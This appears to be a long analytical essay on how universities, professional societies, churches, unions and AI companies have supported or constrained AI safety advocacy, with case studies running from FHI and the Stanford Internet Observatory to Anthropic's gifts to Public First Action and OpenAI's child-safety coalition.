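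Every former staff member Ough interviewed believed the university had meant to throttle their work. However, the faculty's chair declined to be interviewed, and Ough's article appeared in *Asterisk*, a magazine funded by FHI's biggest donor, Open Philanthropy. Anders Sandberg, a senior researcher, wrote the institute's final report. The Oxford Times quotes his complaint in it of "gradual suffocation by faculty bureaucracy". He also warned readers that his account would not be impartial.

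The most convincing criticisms of FHI come from people who worked there. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had set up its research scholars programme, resigned in 2021 and in his letter accused Bostrom of putting his own research ahead of relations with the university. Even Sandberg's report suggests, according to The Decoder, that the institute needed to put more effort into university politics.

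The faculty judged its own work by papers in prestigious philosophy journals, and FHI had grown larger than the faculty while employing mostly non-philosophers. Hosting FHI would have brought the faculty a lot of extra administration and not much credit. The faculty may have been hostile, but these incentives could explain its treatment of FHI without hostility.

FHI's rich supporters could not solve the problem. The institute asked Open Philanthropy to make the case to Oxford's vice-chancellor for more autonomy, but staff told Ough that this was badly received. Staff also considered moving to the physics department or leaving Oxford altogether, but were reluctant to give up the university's name. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which began inside FHI, became independent and has outlived it.

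### How BERI gets around university purchasing

A university group can avoid some of this paperwork if someone outside the university does the spending. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity, does this for research groups for free. A donor gives money to BERI, a group that BERI has accepted asks for something it needs, and BERI buys it. Because the money never enters a university account, the group doesn't have to wait for the university to approve a grant or a purchase.

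The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative's *BERI is seeking new trial collaborators* mentions buying things as small as food, along with equipment and software, providing an Uber account, and hiring experts to help with research. BERI puts the value of its support since 2017 at over $6 million, for projects at Berkeley, Oxford, Stanford, MIT and elsewhere. Open Philanthropy, which gave BERI $70,000 to take on more groups in 2024, described such services as difficult or impossible to get through normal university channels.

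BERI could pay a contractor to help a group during a hiring freeze, but it could not give that person an Oxford post or library card. BERI also depends on much the same donors as the rest of the field. By July 2022 it had received more than $7 million from Jaan Tallinn and more than $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy, according to EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*.

FHI and the groups that BERI supports did research, and an advocacy campaign inside a university would probably have a harder time. It would face the same hiring and purchasing rules, with a weaker claim to academic freedom for anything other than publishing. Delays would also hurt it more, because a legislative committee can schedule a hearing with a week's notice, and a campaign that wanted to send people could not wait for 308 emails. An outside charity could buy their train tickets, within its lobbying limit.

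### The Stanford Internet Observatory

Oxford closed an institute that had few powerful enemies outside the university, but the Stanford Internet Observatory (SIO) had several. SIO studied the abuse of social media, and in 2020 helped run the Election Integrity Partnership, which tracked rumours about voting and sometimes reported posts to the platforms. Republicans in Congress accused SIO of helping the government censor conservatives. A House subcommittee under Jim Jordan alleged a conspiracy between government agencies, technology companies and academics, which the accused denied (Michigan Public, 2024).

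In May 2023 America First Legal, a conservative group founded by Stephen Miller, sued Stanford, two of SIO's leaders and several other organisations. It represented Jim Hoft, who runs the website The Gateway Pundit, and Jill Hines, a Louisiana activist. According to Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled*, conservative groups sued SIO and its researchers three times in all. Jordan's committee also demanded documents covering undergraduates who had worked on the project, and it published the students' names.

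Stanford spent millions of dollars on lawyers to defend them and filed a brief with the Supreme Court in *Murthy v. Missouri*, a related case about the government's contacts with social media companies. In *Stanford files amicus brief in Murthy v. Missouri*, the university also answered the main accusations in a table of myths and facts and promised that SIO would continue to study influence operations.

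But SIO soon lost most of the people who did that work. Alex Stamos, its founding director, left in November 2023. In June 2024 Stanford did not renew the contract of its research manager, Renée DiResta, and Platformer's sources said others on the team of eight had been told to look for jobs. They also said the lab would stop researching elections. Its work on child safety would continue under Jeff Hancock, a professor of communication, along with its journal and annual conference.

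Stanford denied that it had dismantled the lab. The Stanford Internet Observatory attributes its difficulties to founding grants that were about to run out, and says that its staff would still study some questions about misinformation in the 2024 election. The grants may well have been running out, but if Stanford wanted the election research to continue, it could have looked for a way to pay a handful of salaries, as it had paid for the lawyers. It had less choice about the lawyers because it was a defendant, whereas it was unlikely to be sued for letting a contract expire.

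On 1 July 2026 Judge Terry Doughty dismissed the America First Legal case. Discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence, had shown that Hines's pages appeared in only one of the project's files, which an analyst had marked as out of scope. DiResta (2026), in *Happy July 4! We beat Stephen Miller in court*, is grateful to Stanford for paying for the defence, but says she lost her job because of the attacks and that the university did not want to defend the work in public. The table of myths and facts counts against that last complaint, although Stanford could certainly have done more than publish a web page.

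Techdirt's *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed* reports that Doughty first dismissed the case permanently and then issued a second order that allows the plaintiffs to refile. Stanford protected its researchers from the cost of the lawsuit, but this did not save their programme. SIO's election team had broken up two years before the dismissal.

A student group should expect less help than SIO got. SIO was legally part of Stanford, so Stanford could not avoid the case. If Grantable is right about Model A, a lawsuit against MAIA would fall on CBAI, a small charity founded in 2022, and MIT would have to decide whether to help a club it regards as independent.

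### The BART engineers

In 1972 Holger Hjortsvang, Max Blankenzee and Robert Bruder lost their jobs as engineers at Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART) for warning about a safety problem, and had to look to their profession for help. BART was a new railway around San Francisco whose trains would run under automatic control. Hjortsvang had written to his superiors since 1969 about flaws in the control system. In one memo he predicted that once the whole system was running, a failure would stop a train every three and a half hours on average. Blankenzee also wrote memos, and his managers warned him not to become a "troublemaker".

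Late in 1971 the three engineers took their concerns to Daniel Helix, a member of BART's board, who later went to the press. A large majority of the board backed management. On 3 March 1972, after working out who had talked to Helix, managers told the engineers to resign or be fired, then dismissed them without written reasons. This account comes mainly from *Max Blankenzee, Robert Bruder, and Holger Hjortsvang* by Stephen Unger, an engineer who was on their side and helped bring the case to his profession's attention, but several independent studies later confirmed their concerns in general outline. In October 1972, three weeks after the railway opened, a control failure sent a train past the end of the station at Fremont and injured several passengers.

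Bruder had already asked the California Society of Professional Engineers for help. Its local chapter investigated and concluded that the three had acted in the public interest. The society's report to the state senate in June 1972 led to an official investigation of BART. Without the society's support, BART could have dismissed the warnings as the complaints of three difficult employees.

However, the society never got the engineers their jobs back, and it did not follow through on plans for a court case. The IEICE, a Japanese engineering society, recounts that the society's own state leaders accused the chapter of unethical conduct under a rule against criticising other engineers, but later withdrew the accusation and commended the chapter. Anderson (1974), in *Ethical professionals without support*, concluded that engineering societies probably could not protect members who put public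 safety first. Roy Anderson had written the report to the senate and knew how little it had done for the three men.

The IEEE, the main professional society for electrical engineers, did more, but slowly. In March 1974 its committee on the social implications of technology asked the board to support the three engineers, who were suing BART for $885,000. Other committees then reviewed the request. On 9 January 1975, nearly three years after the dismissals, the IEEE filed an *amicus curiae* brief, a legal argument from someone who is not a party to the case.

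The IEEE argued in its brief that every engineer's employment contract includes an unwritten promise to protect public safety, so an employer who dismisses an engineer for keeping that promise breaks the contract. It avoided the question of whether BART's trains were safe. If the court had accepted the contract argument, engineers elsewhere could have used the ruling without persuading their own society to take up their case. The IEEE risked very little, since a society that files a brief doesn't have to pay damages if its side loses.

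BART offered to settle shortly afterwards, reportedly for $75,000, less than a tenth of what the engineers had asked for. They accepted because they were short of money and had weakened their case by falsely telling their managers that they were not behind Helix's intervention. The timing suggests that the brief put some pressure on BART, although the railway was also dealing with a crash and several critical reports. Because the case was settled, no court ruled on the IEEE's argument. In 1978 the IEEE committee gave each engineer an award and $750.

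The case did change the IEEE for a while. In September 1976, the committee decided to investigate other cases of engineers being treated unfairly for following the society's code of ethics. This support seems to have weakened later. *An Input to the Task Force Looking into IEEE Ethics*, a member's proposal on the engineering history website ETHW, sets out what the IEEE should do to "restore full ethical support".

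### Professional societies and AI

An engineer who objected to an unsafe AI model could cite two codes of ethics. Under the IEEE's code, members must disclose dangers to the public promptly and must not retaliate against people who report violations. Under the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main society for computer scientists, members must report signs of risk, and whistleblowing may be necessary if their leaders do not act. These rules would help a dismissed engineer argue that the warning was part of the job. But neither society promises in its code to pay for a lawyer, and the BART engineers were fired even though a code supported them too.

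The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI is much newer. It held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, just before a summit of governments on AI. At a conference like that, a little-known campaigner can meet famous computer scientists, which may help a lot if the campaigner is trying to get a meeting with a minister. A society could offer this kind of help as well as legal briefs.

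Professional societies are probably most useful to people inside AI companies. A researcher who loses a job after raising a safety concern could ask the ACM or the IEEE to file a brief like the one in the BART case, ideally sooner than the roughly three years that one took. A PauseAI organiser who has never worked as an engineer has no such employer to sue, and may not belong to any society that would file a brief.

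## What do churches and unions lend to AI safety campaigns?

Churches and unions already have the members to help a campaign that needs a crowd. A professional society can't do much for such a campaign, though it may be able to help a dismissed engineer. The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) has about 1.8 million members, while PauseAI's French chapter has a little over a hundred paying members. Teachers and churchgoers also live in every congressional district, so a politician takes a bigger risk by ignoring them than by ignoring an AI safety group.

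Members also fund their churches and unions through Sunday collections and dues, and this income is far less exposed to a crash in AI shares than the AI safety field's main donors are. A congregation often has a hall where a new group could meet, perhaps for free, and a pastor its members have known for years. They will probably listen to the pastor on AI for longer than they would to a stranger with a leaflet.

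Churches and unions also have allies in different parties, since American unions work mostly with Democrats and evangelical leaders mostly with Republicans. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns for human control of AI, drew on both churches and unions when it held a Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September 2026. The National's *Bernie Sanders and former Trump adviser to join AI event in Washington* (2026) listed the Archbishop of San Francisco among the participants, along with Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers and Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO. The politicians ranged from Sanders, a socialist, to the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn.

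Chip Roy, a Republican congressman from Texas, spoke there about his fear of mass unemployment. The National's *'Pro-human' or 'sick conspiracy'?* (2026) quotes him as saying that God gave people dominion over the planet and that technology is therefore a tool for them. AI safety researchers seldom make this kind of religious argument, which many of Roy's voters may find more persuasive than a forecast.

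House leaders were harder to persuade. Speaker Mike Johnson accepted the need for some guardrails but wanted companies, not Congress, to police safety, according to NHPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage to promote curbs* (2026). The House planned to vote that week on a bill about data centres and electricity prices, but the bill would not address the dangers of the models themselves.

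### The evangelical letter to Trump

In May 2025, about a dozen evangelical leaders wrote to President Trump about AI. Two of them, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, invited other clergy to sign. Both men had access to Trump that an AI safety group could not have bought. Rodriguez had spoken at Trump's first inauguration, and Moore had served on an evangelical board for Trump's first campaign, according to TIME's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*.

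The leaders called Trump "the AI President" and told him that Divine Providence had put him in a position to guide the technology. They wanted rapid development of AI tools that cure diseases, but not of "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". They asked him to convene an advisory council including people of faith and ethicists.

PauseAI wants much more than that. In The Christian Post's *Evangelicals urge 'AI President' Trump to launch advisory council*, Moore described himself as "both an AI accelerationist and also an AI alarmist". He wanted the United States to innovate faster than any other country, and he cited its thirty-year halt on nuclear power as an example of bad, paranoid policy. A campaigner can use the letter to show a Republican's staff that prominent Christians fear uncontrollable machines, but not that they want AI companies to stop.

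It also doesn't seem to have had much effect on Trump, to whom it was addressed. Sixteen months later, in the week of the Assembly, he dismissed warnings about the need for AI guardrails as part of a "hoax".

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

In January 2026 FLI brought about 90 people to a secret conference at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans, including church leaders, conservative academics, and union representatives. None of them knew who else was coming until they walked into the room, according to a report from The Verge that the Institute for Family Studies republished as *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026).

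FLI released *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) on 4 March. It has 34 principles according to TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI* and 33 according to NHPR. The signatories want to keep humans in charge of AI and prevent it from concentrating power. Their demands include a ban on legal personhood for AI systems, labels on AI-generated content, and criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm.

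More than forty organisations signed. The religious ones include the G20 Interfaith Forum Association and the Congress of Christian Leaders, whose president is Johnnie Moore. The unions are the AFT and SAG-AFTRA, which represents actors. PauseAI and ControlAI also signed. Moore had complained about the halt on nuclear power ten months before his organisation signed alongside PauseAI, which demands a halt on AI.

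Signing the declaration gives the AI safety groups some legitimacy, but it does not commit a signatory to providing money, staff or an office, or make it liable for what PauseAI does next. The churches that owned station wagons used in the Montgomery bus boycott risked much more. An institution can also appear to support a cause while keeping some distance from it. The AFL-CIO's Tech Institute signed the declaration, but the federation is not listed as a signatory. No religious denomination is listed either.

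The churches and unions mainly had to attend and lend their names, while FLI did most of the work one might expect from a sponsor. FLI organised the New Orleans meeting, helped coordinate the declaration and later held the Assembly. Around the time of the declaration, it also launched an $8 million advertising campaign aimed at voters in five states.

The similarly named Pro-Human AI Coalition is a separate body. No church or union is on its steering committee, which consists of FLI, the AI research institute Mila, Omidyar, Ergo Impact and Project Liberty. The coalition plans to coordinate policy work, develop campaign messages and design safer AI systems. Since FLI helped to found one and organise the other, a congressional aide could easily assume that the teachers' union has a say in the coalition's strategy.

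### Why unions might settle for less

Unions worry about AI without prompting from AI safety groups. SAG-AFTRA went on strike for 118 days in 2023, partly over digital copies of actors, and won rules on consent and pay. It wanted its members to have control over how studios used AI and a share of the proceeds, rather than an end to studios' use of AI.

FLI describes its concern in terms that suit unions. Max Tegmark, its chair, told AFP that companies are in a "race to replace" people, and that superintelligence could by definition do every human job. A union leader can agree with this without deciding whether AI might kill everyone. Teachers also have a more immediate reason to be interested, since they see how chatbots affect their pupils.

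The alliance between PauseAI and the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) could break up over a compromise. An AI company could offer the AFT a guarantee that schools will not use its products to replace teachers. The union's leaders were elected to protect jobs, and they would find it hard to reject the offer on the grounds that the company's next model might escape human control. PauseAI would get nothing from the deal and might lose its most useful ally.

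Unions could also provide much more than they have promised. US unions are tax-exempt under section 501(c)(5), so they can lobby without the limits that apply to charities. Large unions have lawyers, experienced lobbyists and phone banks. Two AFT lobbyists working with ControlAI for the month before a vote would probably help it more than the union's logo, but would leave the union less time for its own bills on school funding.

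### Pope Leo XIV's encyclical

Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching) on AI, in May 2026. Popes usually leave the presentation to a cardinal, but Leo presented this one himself, according to Palladium's *The Rival Theologies of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on the needs of workers during the Industrial Revolution. In it, he counsels humility and warns against looking for transcendence in technology instead of faith.

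AI safety campaigners can quote the encyclical without anyone's permission, and a Catholic senator can't easily dismiss Pope Leo as a front for a lobby. But Leo writes as a religious teacher, so campaigners still have to persuade the senator that concern for human dignity is a reason to vote for a particular bill. FLI has put some effort into making that connection. In June its religion team convened a small gathering of clergy, computer scientists and policy experts in Washington. *Building Towards a Beneficial Future Together* (Vish and Khan, 2026) describes the gathering as centred on the encyclical.

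The Vatican has also lent a venue. Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026) reports that the Vatican hosted an assembly of Nobel laureates on AI and nuclear war at Castel Gandolfo, the papal estate outside Rome. The laureates signed a declaration there on 16 July. Bertrand Russell's circle had to settle for an industrialist's home village for a similar purpose. Hosting commits the Vatican to more than a signature would, because it has to decide whom to admit and will share the embarrassment if the event goes badly.

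### The Future of Life Institute's religious grants

Congregations helped pay for the Montgomery boycott, but AI safety groups often fund religious projects instead. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) offered religious projects between $30,000 and $300,000 each, up to $1.5 million in total, in its *Request for Proposals on religious projects tackling the challenges*. It expected most requests to be around $100,000 to $150,000. Applications closed on 2 February 2026. A project could run for three years, but FLI would award only the first year's money at the start and decide later whether to pay the rest.

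FLI required applicants to propose "red lines", moral limits that AI must not cross, but let each group choose its own. Recipients may not spend the money on lobbying, political candidates or advocacy unrelated to AI.

FLI lists sixteen winning projects from several continents. If FLI kept to its budget, they received less than $94,000 each on average. A Presbyterian project will hold monthly online sessions for clergy and congregations, and a Reform Jewish one will inform rabbis about AI. Islamic scholars from across the Middle East and North Africa will write a declaration of principles. The Catholic media organisation New Polity will hold an event in Washington to celebrate the Pope's encyclical and unite Catholics against "inhuman powerful AI", in the words of FLI's summary.

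The best-known American recipient is probably The Gospel Coalition, which runs a popular evangelical website. It will discuss AI in a podcast called *Silicon Spiritualities*, at a retreat and a women's conference, and in training for ministry leaders. WORLD's *The Gospel Coalition confirms grant from anti-AI nonprofit* (2026) appeared on 16 September 2026, the day after the Assembly. FLI's summary of the project does not give the amount. *Give to TGC's AI Initiative*, an undated appeal from The Gospel Coalition, asks supporters to fund the same podcast and does not mention FLI. The appeal may be older than the grant, but donors to the podcast would probably want to know who else was funding it.

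FLI had funded religious work before this programme. It supports a project by the Institute for Security and Technology and the group AI and Faith that prepares clergy to teach their congregations about AI. The project began with evangelical churches in Southern California and mosques around San Francisco and Seattle, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Religious Voices and Responsible AI*. The Future of Life Institute's *Institute for Security and Technology* (2025) records a grant of $242,981, presumably for this project. The churches and mosques give the project an audience that already trusts the teachers.

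A pastor can't use one of the new grants to urge people to call Congress about a bill. His church could still pay for him to do so later, but churches must follow the vague "substantial part" rule on lobbying, so a careful church will do very little of it.

### Does the money buy religious support?

Dossier's *The Missionaries of AI Doom* accuses FLI and its allies of paying faith communities to promote their regulatory agenda. Dossier is a hostile source. It calls FLI "leftist", although FLI gave Steve Bannon a place at its Assembly, and it suggests that clergy might use the money to renovate their buildings, which the funding terms would not allow.

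Dossier is right, however, that FLI representatives shared the 2025 evangelical letter with journalists, as TIME reported at the time. Dossier also argues that FLI wants churches for their moral credibility, and the recipients more or less agree. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST and AI and Faith Launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative* says that religious leaders bring "the trust of millions" to the conversation. The two organisations see that trust as a good reason to include religious leaders, whereas Dossier thinks FLI is exploiting it.

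Other parts of the case are weak. Dossier quotes Gerrit W. Gong, an apostle of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, as saying in October 2025 that "we still need effective altruism", and treats this as praise for the effective altruism movement, the source of much AI safety money. But Gong was asking for care and caution about AI, and he may only have meant altruism that works. Dossier also ties AI safety donors to a letter in which 43 faith leaders opposed a federal override of state AI laws, but doesn't show that anyone paid the signatories.

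More awkwardly for FLI, its *2025 Grants* includes projects by two bodies that signed the declaration in March 2026. The Institute for Family Studies, which researches marriage and children, received $550,000, according to Future of Life Institute's *Institute for Family Studies* (2026). Future of Life Institute's *Faith Matters Foundation* (2026) lists $174,000 for Organized Intelligence, a Latter-day Saint initiative. FLI dated both pages 17 July 2026, so a journalist who saw the signatories in March could not have looked up the amounts there. Organized Intelligence has since received support from the religious programme too.

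Neither grant proves that FLI bought a signature, because FLI would naturally look for groups that already agreed with it, much as the Ford Foundation looked for moderate civil rights groups. To prove the charge, a critic would need to find a religious body that changed its view when it received the money.

Evangelicals were interested in AI long before the religious grants programme. A group of them published a statement of twelve articles on it in April 2019 (Christianity Today, 2019). Church leaders also give reasons of their own. Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, signed a joint statement with other Christian and Jewish leaders in Rome in October 2025. In *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI*, Kim (2026) explains that technology needs a moral purpose and that this won't emerge on its own. Moore called himself an accelerationist, which he probably wouldn't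 have done if FLI had been choosing his words.

But FLI may have influenced which dangers religious leaders talk about. The 2019 statement emphasised God's power and the special place of humans in creation. The 2025 letter, which FLI helped to publicise, warned of uncontrollable smarter-than-human machines, which are also FLI's main worry. The American Security Foundation, which convened the meeting in Rome, is now a member of the Pro-Human AI Coalition. Kim could have fully believed what he signed and still have been responding to an agenda set by others.

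The terms of the religious grants also favor applicants who agree with FLI. Applicants choose their own red lines, but FLI refers them to its position on AI "to assess alignment". A seminary that thought the fear of superintelligence was overblown would be wasting its time by applying. One that came to think so halfway through a project might worry about its second year of funding, which is at FLI's discretion.

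A recipient can partly address this problem by disclosing the grant. Churchgoers will probably trust their pastor less on AI if they first hear about FLI's money from Dossier than if he tells them himself.

### Notre Dame and Anthropic

In December 2025, the University of Notre Dame, a Catholic university in Indiana, announced a $50.8 million grant from the Lilly Endowment for religious work on AI, according to Angelus News' *Notre Dame's $50M grant aims to bring faith-based ethics to AI future*. The grant is more than thirty times the budget of FLI's religious programme. University of Notre Dame's *Notre Dame receives Lilly Endowment grant to support development of faith-based frameworks* records that the endowment, which its founders built on shares in their drug company, had already paid $539,000 for a year of planning.

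The money supports the DELTA Network, named after dignity, embodiment, love, transcendence and agency. It will help create up to 50 college courses on AI ethics and provide resources for pastors and teachers. Meghan Sullivan, the philosopher who directs the network, said, "We're not directly focused on changing technology policy." She is more interested in "forming the souls of users".

DELTA is therefore unlikely to help an AI safety group get a bill through Congress. The grant shows that churches would be discussing AI even without FLI's money, although they might spend more time on homework and loneliness than on extinction. A pastor who has taken one of the courses may also be more willing to hear from a campaigner, or better prepared to disagree with one.

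AI companies have sought out the Church as well. Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah sat beside Leo when the pope presented *Magnifica humanitas*. According to Palladium, Anthropic had already asked for the Church's advice on its "constitution", the document that sets out the values it wants its AI models to have. Olah said that the company needs "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend".

The Church may well improve Anthropic's constitution, and it can advise the company without approving of what it builds. Palladium argues that the Church's view of human beings as limited creatures is in deep tension with Silicon Valley's hope of overcoming those limits. But most people who saw Olah next to the Pope will not have read the encyclical, and PauseAI will find it harder to tell Catholics that their Church is on its side against Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute has also met Pope Leo,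 and it mentioned the visit in its newsletter that autumn.

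## What happens when AI companies back safety advocacy?

In 2026 Anthropic gave $40 million to the advocacy group Public First Action, more than sixty times PauseAI's total budget since 2023. AI companies can also offer campaigns the support of their researchers, who know better than most outsiders what the newest models can do. But the advocates want governments to regulate these companies, so people who hear about the support will wonder what the companies get in return.

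### Why would a company pay for this?

The company's leaders may simply agree with the advocates. Someone who runs an AI company can think the technology is moving dangerously fast and still refuse to slow down alone, because less careful rivals would take the lead. A law that slows every company down would solve that problem.

A company might also want a good reputation with customers, officials and the researchers it hopes to hire. It might expect the rules to hurt its rivals more. If it already tests its models for dangerous abilities, a law that makes everyone do so will cost it little. Or it may think some regulation is inevitable and want to influence what the advocates demand, so that they ask for audits, for example, instead of a halt to AI development.

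A company can have all these motives at once, but they predict somewhat different behaviour. A company that wants a better reputation has little reason to give in secret. One that wants to burden its rivals will favour rules that it already follows or that apply mainly to others. If a company wants influence over the group, the group's demands should soften after the money arrives, but outsiders can check this only if the group published its demands beforehand. Sincere agreement is most believable when the company backs a rule that would cost it a lot, or keeps funding a group that has criticised it. One useful test is therefore how a company responds when advocates it funds attack it, as a team at a Google-funded think tank did in 2017.

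### Google and the Open Markets team

Google, Eric Schmidt and his family's foundation had given more than $21 million since 1999 to New America, a think tank in Washington. Schmidt, the executive chairman of Google's parent company, chaired the think tank until 2016, and its main conference room was named after him, according to Benton Institute's *Google Critic Ousted From New America*, a summary of the New York Times report that made the dispute public. New America also housed Open Markets, a team of about ten people led by Barry Lynn that campaigned against monopolies, including Google's.

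In June 2016 Senator Elizabeth Warren gave the main speech at an Open Markets conference on monopoly. Anne-Marie Slaughter, New America's president, was about to meet Google's top lobbyist and asked Lynn why he had not alerted Google or his own colleagues. Lynn replied that he had told colleagues and that his team did not normally alert outside companies about its events. Slaughter told him to "just THINK about how you are imperilling funding for others" and mentioned that New America was trying to expand its relationship with Google, according to The Intercept (2017), which obtained Lynn's side of the correspondence.

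A year later, in late June 2017, European regulators fined Google $2.7 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results. Lynn posted a statement of about 150 words praising the fine. He says Schmidt then complained to Slaughter. The statement disappeared from New America's website and came back a few hours later without explanation. On 29 June Slaughter told Lynn that Open Markets would have to leave. They spent two months trying to agree on how to make it independent, and she fired him on 30 August, the day the New York Times story appeared.

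The two sides disagree about why. Sarah Miller, a member of Lynn's team, told Axios (*Researcher parts ways with Google-funded think tank*, 2017) that Schmidt had allegedly given Slaughter an ultimatum that either the team or the funding would go. A Google spokesperson denied that Schmidt had threatened the funding or taken part in the decision, and said the company's 2017 contribution had not changed. In *New America's Response to the New York Times* (2017), Slaughter called the suggestion that Google had lobbied her "absolutely false". She blamed Lynn's repeated refusal to meet New America's standards of openness and collegiality, and pointed out that Google had known his team's position for more than ten years.

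The unchanged contribution proves little, since New America was by then getting rid of the team. Slaughter's complaint about collegiality is also harder to separate from Google than she suggests. She told Lynn in 2017 that his behaviour had troubled her for over a year, and in her emails a year earlier she was upset partly because he had not warned Google about the conference. Schmidt may never have threatened anyone, but New America's fundraisers could worry about the next gift without hearing from him, and Slaughter's 2016 email shows that at least one of them was worried.

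Lynn and his colleagues formed an independent group, now called the Open Markets Institute. The split did not silence Lynn, who hoped to influence candidates before the 2018 midterm elections, as Fortune (2017) reported. But a less well-known team might not have found new funding to pay ten people.

### Access Now and the Partnership on AI

Companies can also offer advocates a hearing instead of money. The Partnership on AI, which Google, Microsoft, Amazon and other large technology companies formed in 2016, brings companies together with civil society groups to discuss how to use AI responsibly. By 2020 it had more than 100 members, over half of them nonprofit, civic or human rights groups, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020).

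Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, resigned from the Partnership on AI on 13 October 2020, about a year after joining. On joining, it said that it wanted to help create and enforce ways of holding people accountable for harm, and that ethical principles could only be a first step towards binding rules. In its resignation letter, it complained that civil society had an "increasingly smaller role" in the Partnership, and that it had not seen the Partnership change member companies' attitude or get them to consult civil society systematically. Access Now also wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance, and had concluded that a body with such divided members would never recommend one.

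This account comes from one former member, Access Now, which also said it had learned from the conversations. Still, it suggests that nonprofits had little effect on the companies despite being a majority of the Partnership's members. In June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft all announced limits on selling facial recognition to the police. The protests probably influenced them more than the Partnership did.

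Leaving was also much easier for Access Now than for Lynn's team. Access Now wrote a letter and went back to its own campaigns, with its own staff and money.

### Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action

Public First Action is a 501(c)(4) led by Republican and Democratic strategists. It campaigns for AI safeguards and passes money to three super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on election advertising but have to name their donors. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) says the group can use both gifts only for public education and policy work, not to influence the election of any candidate. The February announcement did not mention this condition, and Bloomberg Government's headline, *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026), gives the opposite impression.

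The condition restricts the group less than it seems to, because if Anthropic pays for polling and public education, Public First Action can spend more of its other money on elections. According to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), the group had raised over $80 million by 30 June, the first $20 million of it from Anthropic. Other donors gave the remaining $60 million or so, which is close to the $63 million that the Public First network says it spent on the midterms. The group could therefore have kept to Anthropic's terms, but without Anthropic's money it probably could not have done as much public education at the same time.

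Some other donors also have ties to Anthropic. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* names Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as one of them. Earlier in the campaign, Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* found six individuals who had given directly to the super PACs, including the Anthropic researchers Jan Leike and Peter Lofgren. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley, made the largest of these gifts, $500,000, to counteract the AI industry's political spending.

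Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million more to the super PACs from donors it would not name, although Anthropic did announce its own gifts. Withholding donors' names is legal and fairly common, but awkward for a group that lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue. Its main opponent, the super PAC Leading the Future, names all its donors but also funds a 501(c)(4) that does not.

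Anthropic's motives are harder to determine. Anthropic (2026) argued in February that the rules it supports would bring more scrutiny of "companies like ours, not less". In July it went further, saying that governments should eventually be able to slow or block the release of a model that poses a serious risk of catastrophe. That power could do great harm to Anthropic's business. Anthropic also wants transparency rules to apply only to companies that develop the most powerful models, which doesn't fit the suspicion that it is trying to crush start-ups.

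Some of the policies Anthropic supports would mainly hurt its competitors. The priorities it listed in February include export controls on AI chips, which would slow Chinese companies. Anthropic also wants to stop "distillation attacks", in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of a better one. The programmer Simon Willison notes that Anthropic called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation while denying it had ever advocated a ban on open-weights models, which anyone can download. Anthropic could sincerely believe that these measures make the world safer and still benefit from them.

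Public First Action was new when the first gift arrived, so there is no long record of earlier demands to show whether Anthropic changed them. It is unclear whether the group has ever opposed Anthropic in public. If it hasn't, the two may not have disagreed about anything important yet, or the group may have kept its disagreements quiet.

### OpenAI and the child-safety coalition

OpenAI's best-known venture into child-safety advocacy grew out of a dispute with Common Sense Media, a child advocacy group. In 2025, OpenAI's lobbyists opposed a California bill on children and chatbots that the group had co-sponsored, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Each side then proposed its own ballot measure. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* reports that they merged the two measures in January 2026, to general surprise.

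Common Sense Media (2026) says it wrote the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, the ballot measure it backed with OpenAI. The act would have required companies to use age checks to protect children, stop chatbots from simulating romances with them, and end advertising aimed at children. The News International's *OpenAI, Common Sense Media back AI safety ballot* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was to put at least $10 million into the campaign.

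OpenAI's role in that announcement was public. But OpenAI was also behind the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, which asked child-safety groups to endorse similar proposals, and many of them apparently didn't know OpenAI was involved. The San Francisco Standard broke the story and, according to Gizmodo, described the coalition as "entirely funded" by OpenAI. The connection was on the public record, since OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a state campaign finance form, includes "sponsored by OpenAI" in the coalition's name. However, people who run children's charities don't usually check campaign finance forms before replying to such requests.

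Mysterium VPN's company blog, which relays more of the Standard's findings, says that three OpenAI lawyers formed the coalition on 8 January. In February the coalition's emails called the initiative "sponsored by Common Sense" and mentioned OpenAI only in the small print of an attached flyer. The coalition's homepage and membership page did not mention OpenAI. NBC Bay Area, as summarised in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence*, reported that OpenAI was "joining forces" with the coalition, which implied that someone else had started it.

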